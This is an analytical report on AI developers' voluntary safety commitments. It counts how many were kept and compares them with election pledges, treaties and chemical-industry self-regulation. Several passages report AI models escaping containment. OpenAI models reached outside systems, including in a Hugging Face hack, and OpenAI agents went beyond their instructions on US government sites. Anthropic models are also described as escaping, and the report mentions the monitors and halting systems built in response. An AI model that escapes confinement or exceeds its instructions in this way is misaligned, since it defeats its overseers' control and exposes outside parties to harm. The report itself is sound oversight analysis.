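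Outside evaluations supported the claim that Mythos Preview was dangerous. It was the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute. A review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear whether the model had brought a practical gain in finding them.

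Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales by restricting the model. It had withdrawn its pledge to pause in February, and no other published promise appears to have required the restriction. Other motives may have contributed, since a company can also limit access to a large model because it is expensive to run, and Anthropic benefits more than most from a reputation for caution. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, calls the company the industry's "self-appointed safety leader". Safety is still the best explanation, given the independent evidence about the model's abilities.

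The restriction may have achieved less than Anthropic hoped, because people fix flaws much more slowly than an AI finds them. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported that VulnCheck, a security firm, had reviewed Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. If most of those 4,866 were still open in November, a two-month head start was too short for the defenders to finish, and the safeguards on Fable 5 mattered more than the wait.

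OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 that June is weaker evidence of restraint, because the US government had asked for it.

### OpenAI's summer slowdown

In July and again in September, OpenAI models got past controls meant to confine them and reached outside systems. The company stopped some of its work both times.

After the Hugging Face hack in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which other work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for good answers) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 August without giving its start or end date. It said its largest planned reinforcement learning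 run was still on hold while it studied smaller runs for evidence of how the model would behave. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also moved resources to safety.

OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. The cost is plausible, since idle researchers and postponed runs are expensive. But OpenAI had good reasons to stop apart from its promises. Its models had just broken into another company's systems, and a second break-in would have exposed it to lawsuits and regulation. Stopping was responsible, but it is hard to call it a sacrifice for the sake of OpenAI's safety policy.

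Astra's case is different because OpenAI had committed to safeguards in advance. Its Preparedness Framework requires them even during development for a model rated Critical, and on 7 August OpenAI could no longer rule out that rating for Astra. The requirement did not depend on Astra having caused the July incident, and OpenAI says the model took no part in it.

OpenAI later said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks to strengthen its protections. It released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the warning. OpenAI didn't publish the original launch date, so the release may have been delayed by only a few days or by longer. OpenAI stopped the work that fell short of its new security controls and let the rest continue. A shortage of chips or an unfinished product wouldn't explain that choice, though either might also have slowed Astra.

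So this delay counts as a promise kept at some sacrifice, although OpenAI continued part of the work its framework arguably required it to halt. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. That is true only of development, because Anthropic had already held back the release of Mythos Preview over cyber concerns.

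### The September pause

The next pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and was broader than the August one. The public did not learn of it until 25 September. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models and stopped running them with tools, while ChatGPT and the public API continued as usual.

Accounts differ slightly on what triggered OpenAI's pause. OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). But the pause began the day a research model gained limited internet access, which is the more likely cause. OpenAI considered that incident less serious than the earlier ones.

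In August, OpenAI announced a rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't quickly dismiss a top-priority alert. That rule may have applied in September, when, according to 北京商报, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. If the alert had top priority, OpenAI kept its promise by stopping that run, only weeks after making it. OpenAI also halted all its other frontier training for eleven days, which the rule did not require.

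A shortage of computing power may also have given OpenAI a reason to stop training. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra had strained the company's computing power so badly that by 11 September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan. A company that is short of chips loses less by pausing training if it can use some of the freed chips to serve customers. But a shortage would more likely lead to a gradual shift than to an abrupt stop on the day of an incident. OpenAI also decided to abandon the affected training run and start a new one with more alignment measures, which wastes computing power.

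OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, says that frontier training now runs with no live internet access and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These safeguards are specific, but outsiders can't tell how many were ready on 1 October.

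On 28 September, while the pause was still on, OpenAI also announced that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" when the company weighed that persistence against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a new model would have been an obvious thing to unveil.

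The framework might have required this delay as well, since OpenAI had promised not to release models at its higher danger levels without sufficient safeguards. But Jain mentioned a standard without specifying it or saying who had set it. The news also came the day before AI executives met President Trump, when looking careful could have helped OpenAI, although the Wall Street Journal had the story before OpenAI confirmed it. OpenAI may well have kept a promise here, but the evidence is weaker than for the original Astra.

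### Anthropic's delays in November

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from large amounts of text and other data. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay.

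Amodei described two other delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) presents the six weeks mainly as a delay to a public release, but Amodei applied that figure to pretraining, and the pause on releases has no end date.

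No earlier commitment appears to have required any of this, so Anthropic could have started the run in November without breaking one. Amodei wrote that the company had "recently decided" to demand a higher standard for its next generation of models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends much stronger security for models that can automate AI research, but as advice to the whole industry. Anthropic seems to be moving towards following that advice, which is welcome.

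### How much does a six-week delay cost?

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that models how AI might develop, estimated a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the project's model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

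The estimate is so low largely because Anthropic hasn't stopped its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks finding better training methods and use them in the run that starts in January. Simple hostility probably doesn't explain the low estimate, since the project was fairly positive about another of Anthropic's measures. However, the project might be expected to find any short pause inadequate, because it proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) describes.

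The two judgments also measure different things. The estimate of two or three days is for how much later dangerous AI arrives, while Anthropic's cost is the business it loses if its next model reaches customers six weeks late. That loss could be large even if the delay hardly slows progress at the frontier. Postponing danger also wasn't the main purpose Amodei gave. If Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile for a reason the estimate doesn't cover.

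Anthropic probably lost less by pausing because it had launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November and so had a new model to sell while it held back the next ones. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by a similar amount that autumn, so Anthropic may not have lost much ground to its closest rival. Another asks whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and wanted its chips for the later stages of training, in which case the "pause" would be part of a normal cycle. A third replies that an insider would probably expose such a blatant pretence. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what Anthropic was using its chips for in December.

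According to 北京商报, by late September Anthropic had responded to its own models' escapes by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, freezing the configuration of some training environments and pausing non-essential training.

Anthropic's chief executive claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts only part of this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. That seems a fair reading of the delays too. The wait before pretraining looks voluntary and moderately costly. The pause on releases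 is harder to judge, because a company whose filters don't work well enough may have little choice but to pause.

### New promises that will come due

Several of these announcements contain commitments that outsiders can judge later.

| Developer and promise | When it calls for action | What could show whether the developer kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: delay pretraining further if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security | January 2027 | An account of what had improved by then |
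| Anthropic: release no new frontier model generally until its misuse filters improve | At its next general release | Test results for the new filters |
| Anthropic: wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research | Whenever it has a new frontier model | Internal dates, confirmed by outside evaluators |
| OpenAI: review a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release | At each move | A dated summary of each review |

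The 14-day wait may be the most important of them. Developers now use their newest models to help build the next ones, and a waiting period interrupts that cycle. Lifland reports that if Anthropic kept up the wait the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Because the wait applies to every new model, it could delay dangerous abilities more than the six-week pause. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

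Anthropic adopted the wait "as an experiment", so it can drop the rule without breaking a promise. The rule's effect will also depend on what the company treats as a new frontier model. If small upgrades are exempt, a developer could improve its research tools in many steps and never have to wait. METR's staff inside Anthropic are well placed to check both the dates and the definition.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues more broadly that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the detailed arguments about risk that airlines and nuclear plants have to make. But OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for it, so if it continued a run with weak documents, it would fall short of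 an aim but not break a firm promise.

Anthropic has already met one goal that is easy to score. It planned to build, by 1 January 2027, an automated system at least as good at finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October, after comparing the system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic set the goal and graded the result itself, but it gave a date and a standard of comparison in advance. The delay to pretraining has a date, January 2027, but no comparable standard for judging whether Anthropic has made enough progress, and the pause on general releases has no date or standard.

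Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he is convinced that developers can make the technology safe. In parentheses, he adds the largest new promise, that Anthropic would stop if it ever lost that conviction. Unlike the pledge Anthropic withdrew in February, this promise has no threshold, so only the company's leaders would know when it applied.

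## How many promises of each type were kept?

Developers kept their promise on time in 54 of 102 documented cases. They kept it late in five cases and partly in seven, broke it in ten, and withdrew or weakened it in nine. Public evidence doesn't settle the other 17.

The total is a poor guide because it mixes very different promises. Sixteen of the 54 successes are companies joining the same US government consortium. Without them, the share kept on time drops from 53% to 44%.

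### The count by type

Each case is one company's promise coming due at one moment, such as a launch, a deadline or the day a model reached a threshold. "Kept" means the company did what it promised on time and in full. A promise that a company withdrew or weakened never came due in its original form, but it still counts as one case because the count would otherwise miss it. The count excludes promises that weren't yet due and delays that no promise clearly required.

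| Type, and what the row counts | Cases | Kept | Late | Partly | Broken | Withdrawn or weakened | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports (launches, 2025–26) | 15 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety frameworks (original Seoul signatories) | 16 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside testing (flagship models, 2025 and 2026) | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weight security (disputes over Anthropic's 2025 standard) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
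| Rewards for flaw reports (White House signatories) | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Joining an information-sharing forum (same companies) | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Content marking (signatories with image or sound models) | 8 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Usage rules (military and surveillance limits, Grok's images) | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Capability thresholds (crossings, early warnings, xAI's honesty limit, pause pledges) | 13 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

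Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all promised outside red-teaming, and the row for outside testing covers their flagship models. The Future of Life Institute examined one set of these models in mid-2025 and another in 2026. All four models in the 2026 set (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark) had outside tests before release. OpenAI and Google said the longest continuous access they gave any tester was between two and three weeks. Much of this evidence comes from the companies' own answers to a survey. Llama 4, from the 2025 set, is marked "unknown" because Meta listed no outside evaluations but hadn't promised to list them.

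The four withdrawn pause pledges are the most debatable entries. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Anthropic's withdrawal is clear from its own documents. Counting only Anthropic's withdrawal would change the share of threshold promises kept on time from four of thirteen to four of ten.

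### How the rules change the result

Under the strict rule in the next table, a promise counts as kept only if it was kept on time and in full, and a withdrawn promise counts as broken. Under the generous rule, promises kept late or in part also count as kept, and withdrawn promises are excluded. Where some outcomes are unknown, the low end of the range assumes all those promises were broken, and the high end assumes they were all kept.

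| Type | Strict rule | Generous rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports | 53–60% | 80–87% |
| Safety frameworks | 38% | 63% |
| Outside testing | 75–100% | 75–100% |
| Weight security | 0–67% | 0–100% |
| Rewards for flaw reports | 50–100% | 50–100% |
| Joining a forum | 100% | 100% |
| Content marking | 63–75% | 88–100% |
| Usage rules | 14% | 67% |
| Capability thresholds | 31–54% | 56–89% |

Developers published eight of fifteen model reports on time (53%). Counting the three late reports as kept promises raises the rate to 73%. Including them is reasonable for a researcher comparing models a year later, but not for a user who needed the report on launch day.

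The figure for usage rules changes the most, from 14% to 67%, because four of the seven cases are rules that companies relaxed. It makes sense to count those cases as failures when judging whether a rule will last, but to leave them out when measuring whether companies obey their rules, since nobody can disobey a rule that no longer exists.

The unit of counting affects the rate even more. The row for model reports counts each launch separately. Counting one promise per company instead, kept only if the company published every report in the sample on time and in full, lowers the rate from 53% to 20%. Anthropic, which had only one launch in the sample, kept the promise, and the other four companies didn't. On its voluntary commitments page, Anthropic describes publishing documentation "with each new model family release", and counting by model family would give yet another denominator.

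Counting by launch seems better for reports, because a company that misses one of eight reports has behaved differently from one that misses all eight. But it also gives more weight to companies that release often, and OpenAI accounts for eight of the fifteen launches.

The usage row leaves out OpenAI's reported actions against abusive networks because outsiders see these successes only when the company announces them. Adding forty of them would raise the strict rate from 14% to 87%, but it would add none of the networks that OpenAI missed.

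Counting vague promises can widen the possible range for the share of promises kept. Eight companies reportedly made an unpublished agreement at Bletchley. Counting it as eight cases with unknown outcomes would widen the range for outside testing from 75–100% to 38–100%, without adding any evidence about testing.

### What the unknown cases allow

If a developer made *n* promises and is known to have kept *k*, and the outcome of *u* is unknown, the true rate is between *k/n* and *(k + u)/n*. Eight of 16 companies had documented a programme for flaw reporting. If the other eight count as unknown, the rate is between 50% and 100%.

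Companies disclose little about how they secure model weights, so a count reveals little about how often they kept these promises. The table has only three disputes about one company, so the scorecard by Wang and colleagues gives a broader picture. In the version with the 23% score, 11 of 48 points had adequate public evidence, so the true score could be anywhere from 23% to 100%. Without Palantir, the range is 18% to 100%.

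The data give no reason to prefer the middle of that range to either end, so the midpoint isn't a best guess. The true rate could be at the top only if every silent company had all the protections it promised, which is hard to believe, but we can't rule it out from the scorecard. The rate could also be below 18%, the bottom of the range, if some companies described their own security inaccurately.

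Dropping the unknown cases would be worse, because only successes would be left and the rate would be 11 out of 11.

### What small numbers allow

If a developer has kept three promises out of four, its overall rate could still be far from 75%. A developer that keeps only a third of its promises would keep at least three out of four about one time in nine, and one that keeps 95% would break at least one of the four nearly one time in five.

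A confidence interval puts limits on this sort of luck. The usual textbook formula gives 33% to 117% here, which is impossible. The Wilson interval works better for small samples. With p = *k/n* and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For three promises kept out of four, this is (1.230 ± 0.641)/1.960, or about 30% to 95%. So the record would be compatible with a developer that usually breaks its promises or one that almost always keeps them.

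Eight of the fifteen reports were on time, a strict rate of 53%, with an interval of about 30% to 75%. Allowing for the possibility that the one unknown report was also on time raises the upper end to 80%. For usage rules, developers kept one promise out of seven, a strict rate of 14%, with an interval of 3% to 51%. Because the intervals overlap, the difference between the two rates is weak evidence that developers will keep promises about reports more often than promises about usage rules in future.

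The intervals understate the real uncertainty because the calculation assumes that the cases resemble independent random draws, which they don't. Some launches are in the table because somebody complained about them, and a wider interval doesn't correct for that. Decisions by the same company also tend to be similar, so fifteen launches by five companies contain less information than fifteen launches by fifteen companies would.

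The Seoul deadline is different because its row covers all sixteen original signatories. Six of the sixteen kept it on time, and that count needs no interval as a description of what happened, though the grading of individual frameworks is open to dispute. An interval becomes relevant only when someone uses those sixteen to predict what companies will do at the next deadline.

### How political scientists count election pledges

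Researchers have been checking whether politicians keep their promises since at least the 1960s, and have already run into most of these problems. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. A manuscript version with slightly fewer pledges explains the method in detail.

Researchers who study election pledges first list the pledges in each party's programme and then check what happened to each one, so a dull promise that a government kept counts as much as a broken one that caused a scandal. This method is the most important thing for a register of AI promises to copy, because most evidence about developers starts with a failure.

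Thomson and colleagues define a pledge as a commitment to one specific action or outcome, where one can clearly tell whether it happened. Firm language is neither necessary nor sufficient. "We support" can introduce a pledge if the policy is specific, while "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families" is only rhetoric.

By this standard, the promise to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit is a pledge, but the promise to keep weights in an "appropriately secure environment" probably isn't. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that many commitments in the developers' own policies are also too vague for outsiders to determine whether a company has kept them.

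An AI register should separately list promises that are too vague to test and publish their share of each company's total. If it discarded them, a company could get a perfect score by promising one easy thing precisely and everything else vaguely.

Researchers agreed less often on what counts as a pledge than on whether a party had kept it. Nine researchers separately marked the pledges in part of a 2008 Canadian Conservative manifesto, and pairs of them agreed 74% of the time on average. When seven researchers judged whether parties had fulfilled 40 pledges fully, partly or not at all, average agreement was 93%. The second test was easier in one respect, because a specialist on each country had already gathered the evidence for the others.

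Wang and colleagues' two scorers agreed only about as often as the researchers who graded pledges, even though the scorers only had to answer yes or no. The scoring included nearly every clause of the White House text, even commitments to "empowering" teams and "advancing privacy", which a pledge researcher would probably have rejected as untestable. An AI register should measure how often its judges agree on which commitments are testable and on whether each was kept, and it should give them all the same file of evidence.

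Thomson and colleagues classify pledges as fully, partially or not fulfilled, but merge the first two categories for their main analysis because the Italian and Spanish data didn't separate them. Their main result is therefore that governing parties at least partially fulfilled 59% of their pledges. A register should keep the categories separate and publish the rate with and without partially fulfilled pledges.

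The researchers separately analyse promises to maintain the status quo. Parties at least partly fulfilled 89% of these, and excluding them lowers the overall rate from 59% to 56%. Anthropic's promise at Seoul to publish a framework is comparable, because it already had one. When several coalition parties make the same pledge, the main analysis counts it once. An AI register would need a similar rule, because a company's White House promise, Seoul promise and own policy may all require the same report.

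Counting late and partial performance, AI developers kept 66 of 102 promises, or 65%, slightly more than the governing parties' 59%. But a party in a coalition needs its partners' votes to keep a pledge, while a developer can publish a report whenever it likes. British governments, which held parliamentary majorities by themselves in every case studied, at least partly fulfilled 86% of their pledges. Neither comparison shows who is more honest, because the mix of promises differs too much.

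Election research gives a reason to distrust general impressions. Naurin, Royed and Thomson conclude in *Party Mandates and Democracy* that parties act on a majority of their pledges in most countries, most of the time. Yet most citizens are sceptical, according to a summary of *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017) on the journal's website. The same people can often tell whether a party kept a specific promise.

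A developer can replace its safety framework at any time, whereas a political party generally can't revise the manifesto it was elected on. A register of AI promises would therefore need a dated copy of each version, the event that makes each promise due, and a verdict based on the wording in force on the day the promise came due.

### Existing trackers

Anthropic has made the most visible attempt by a developer to list its own promises. Its page listed 72 when it opened in November 2024, according to *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* (Swift, 2024). Anthropic last updated the page on 23 July 2026 and keeps half-yearly archives, which make changes easier to trace.

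Anthropic's page is useful as an index, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic kept each promise. Anthropic groups its practices by theme and lists the related agreements under each, so a reader can't easily match one promise to one action. Anthropic also writes there that it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 "to reflect our current understanding of AI", but doesn't mention that the update removed the pledge to pause.

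The G7 has a reporting framework in which companies answer a common questionnaire, published by the OECD. This should make companies easier to compare. But Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers readers to the company's own page for the opening question, so the report and the page don't provide independent evidence.

Watchdogs do judge whether companies kept their promises. Besides its Seoul tracker, the Midas Project runs Watchtower, a site that records changes to safety policies and alleged violations, as Gallagher describes. Watchtower is good for finding cases, but it doesn't systematically log kept promises, so nobody can use it to calculate what share of promises were kept.

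Trackers also go out of date. The Future of Life Institute lists two by Zach Stein-Perlman, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, that were last updated in September 2025. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates the content of safety frameworks, was still updating its ratings in July 2026. A register that wasn't updated for a year would miss many of the launches it was meant to count, and they are hard to reconstruct once companies have changed their pages.

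## Do cost and ease of checking explain which promises are kept?

Cost explains a good part of which promises developers keep, and ease of checking explains much less. Developers kept 62–77% of the low-cost promises in the count on time and in full, compared with 22–43% of the costly ones. They kept promises at about the same rate whether or not outsiders could easily check them. They seldom broke a costly promise outright, because they usually rewrote it first.

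A plausible hypothesis is that developers keep promises that are cheap and easy to check, and break or rewrite those that are expensive or hard to check. Skipping a safety report saves a company some staff time, and somebody will probably notice within days. The company saves much more if it skimps on protecting its model weights, and outsiders may never find out.

### Sorting the promises

A promise is costly here when keeping it takes a lot of money, sales or time from the developer. It is easy to check when an outsider can usually tell from public material whether the developer kept it. For each type, the grid gives the strict rate, which counts a promise as kept only if the developer kept it on time and in full.

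| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Model reports (53–60%); safety frameworks (38%); rewards for flaw reports (50–100%); joining a forum (100%); marking images and sound (63–75%) | Outside testing (75–100%) |
| Costly | Usage rules (14%) | Weight security (0–67%); capability thresholds (31–54%) |

Reports, frameworks and bounties mostly take staff time, and anyone can look for them on a company's website. Forums publish their members' names, so membership is easy to check. Marking an image barely changes the product, and people can test a file for the mark themselves. Outside testing takes only a few weeks of access, but the public often can't tell whether it happened.

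Protecting model weights requires expensive controls that slow down the company's own researchers, and publishing the details would help thieves. Safeguards for dangerous models use computing power and can delay a launch, and only the developer knows how its model scored in testing. A company that limits military use can lose large contracts. The public can read those limits but mostly can't see what the customer does with the model.

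Some of these placements are debatable. Banning ordinary scammers is cheap and hard to check, but nobody can calculate a rate for it. xAI could probably have blocked Grok's sexualised images cheaply too, but moving that case to the low-cost group hardly changes the totals.

| Group | Cases | Kept | Unknown | Possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 79 | 49 | 12 | 62–77% |
| Costly | 23 | 5 | 5 | 22–43% |
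| Easy to check | 78 | 44 | 10 | 56–69% |
| Hard to check | 24 | 10 | 7 | 42–71% |

Excluding the sixteen companies that joined the same consortium lowers the share of low-cost promises kept to 52–71%, but the gap between low-cost and costly promises remains. The gap mostly disappears if withdrawn promises are excluded and late or partial performance counts as keeping a promise, with 75–90% of low-cost promises kept and 50–86% of costly ones.

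All nine withdrawn or weakened promises were of the costly types (six, if Anthropic's is the only pause pledge that counts). But eight of the ten breaches involved promises that cost little to keep and were easy to check: two missing model reports and six missing safety frameworks. The hypothesis is therefore roughly right about which promises companies withdraw or weaken, but wrong about which they break. A company has good reason to remove a costly rule before it applies, since that looks better than ignoring it afterwards, but companies rarely bother to revise a promise to publish a document.

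### Two errors in the evidence

Scores based on public documents favour promises that are easy to check. Wang and colleagues gave a company zero for protecting its model weights, however well it did so, if it did not disclose the protections. They acknowledge that security concerns might lead companies to keep such practices private.

Differences in what companies publish could produce a large gap in scores even if developers kept every type of promise equally often. Suppose they keep 80% of each type, and public documents confirm 90% of the kept promises about marking content but only 25% of those about weight security. They would score 72% on marking and 20% on weight security. The actual scores were 92% and about 20%, so most of that gap might come from what companies publish.

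Lists of breaches have the opposite fault. If developers break 20 out of 100 promises of each type, and outsiders notice 90% of the visible breaches but 10% of the hidden ones, a watchdog will list 18 visible breaches and two hidden ones. A reader might then wrongly conclude that developers keep their promises about security far better than their promises about reports. These errors don't neatly cancel out, because they affect different sources by different amounts. In the count, most hidden conduct is "unknown", which is why the range for promises that are hard to check is so wide.

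The grid's nine types of promise are also too few for a statistical finding. If we count every unknown case as a failure, the three costly types have the three lowest success rates. A random ordering of the nine types would produce that result once in 84 tries, but those odds overstate the evidence, because whoever decides which types are "costly" already knows how they turned out, and the same few companies appear in nearly every type. If we instead count every unknown case as a success, safety frameworks have a lower rate than either weight security or capability thresholds.

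In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) examines six ways of governing AI, including developers' voluntary commitments. Rost found that some kinds of oversight weaken as the AI becomes more capable than its overseers, but couldn't tell whether capability was the cause or whether the most capable systems happened to have the weakest institutions. Judging the effect of cost on promises presents a similar problem, because promises that cost more to keep also differ from others in ways such as how vague they are.

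### Cases that don't fit

Late safety reports are the hardest case for the hypothesis to explain. Part of the reason may be that a company whose report isn't ready on launch day has to delay the model or publish late, and holding back a flagship model for three weeks costs far more than writing the report. This may well explain the late report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It doesn't explain well why OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-5.4 Pro, since it published one for a related model the same day.

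Companies also face few consequences for getting caught, and without consequences, easy checking doesn't deter them. Google, OpenAI and xAI all drew public criticism for late or missing reports, but none is known to have lost important customers over it.

Developers have also kept some costly promises. Anthropic refused to drop its two limits on military use, and OpenAI slowed work on Astra. Anthropic's refusal is an exception to the hypothesis because the company knew that it risked most of its defence business. A company that markets itself on safety might lose more through damage to its reputation if it gave in than it would by losing the Pentagon's business. But the cost has to be estimated beforehand. If every possible benefit can be counted afterwards, any kept promise can be explained as the less costly choice, and no case could contradict the hypothesis. The convictions of the people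 running a company probably matter as well.

Another weakness is that developers may avoid promising whatever would be expensive, which would make their record of keeping promises look better than their conduct. OpenAI held back its text watermark largely for fear of losing customers, but this broke no promise because the company had never promised to mark text.

### When a good record means little

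Political scientists had this argument about treaties in the 1990s. The managerial school had found that states usually comply with international agreements even though hardly anyone punishes violations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted the finding but thought it was little evidence of how well states would keep demanding agreements, because states choose which treaties to sign and mostly choose ones that require modest changes.

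They compare this to a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts. The orchestras in her district have had 75% fewer rehearsals than before, yet they make no more mistakes than those in a neighbouring district. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

Downs and colleagues call the missing factor "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties need stronger punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In a standard repeated game, a threat to retaliate for *k* periods deters cheating if

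D − C ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵏ)(C − N)

D is a country's payoff in the period when it cheats, C its payoff when both countries comply, and N its payoff when neither does. The discount factor δ measures how much a country values the next period compared with this one. With δ = 0.95, as in the paper's example, the sum is about 1.85 for two periods of retaliation and 19 for permanent retaliation. The example starts with two countries that charge each other 100% tariffs. Two periods of retaliation can support a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

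AI developers have no comparable way to punish one another. If one company drops a costly safeguard, its competitors can't make it worse off by dropping theirs, except by making the whole industry more dangerous. If this argument is right, voluntary promises should be shallow or last only until they become expensive.

The Seoul frameworks allow a rough adjustment for depth. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks, so they had to do little to keep the promise. If all three are among the six original signatories that fully met the deadline, only three of the other thirteen did, which lowers the rate from 38% to 23%. Wang and colleagues made a similar point when they recommended that companies explain whether they had acted differently than they would have anyway.

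Members of the managerial school reasonably reply that most violations come from unclear wording, a lack of capacity or changes beyond anyone's control, and that punishment is usually expensive and can wreck future cooperation. They trust technical help and openness more. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that a high chance of discovery deters cheating even without sanctions, because cheaters who expect to be caught have less to gain.

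Late model reports are evidence against the argument that developers keep promises when a breach would be discovered, since the delays were certain to be noticed. Lack of capacity is also a weak explanation for broken promises. METR's list shows no published framework for IBM or Samsung, though both could surely produce one. They may have thought that a promise about frontier models barely applied to them, which would support Wang and colleagues' advice to aim commitments at particular kinds of company.

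A shallow promise can still be useful. Downs and colleagues see nothing wrong with easy agreements in themselves, and a safety report informs its readers even if the company would have published it anyway. But a good record on easy promises isn't a reason to expect a developer to keep hard ones.

### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry is a closer comparison because its companies also wrote their own rules. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989 the main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its six codes covered more than 100 management practices.

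*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies and found that the members had improved their environmental performance no faster. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

The details of the codes resemble those of the AI developers' frameworks. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members for persistent failure, but it had never done so.

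King and Lenox also describe how such a programme can make things worse. Without it, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can use the differences to identify the bad ones. A common code creates a "smoke screen" by making all the companies look alike. Something similar could happen with safety frameworks if readers treat publishing one as a sign of care, whether it sets strict capability thresholds or none at all.

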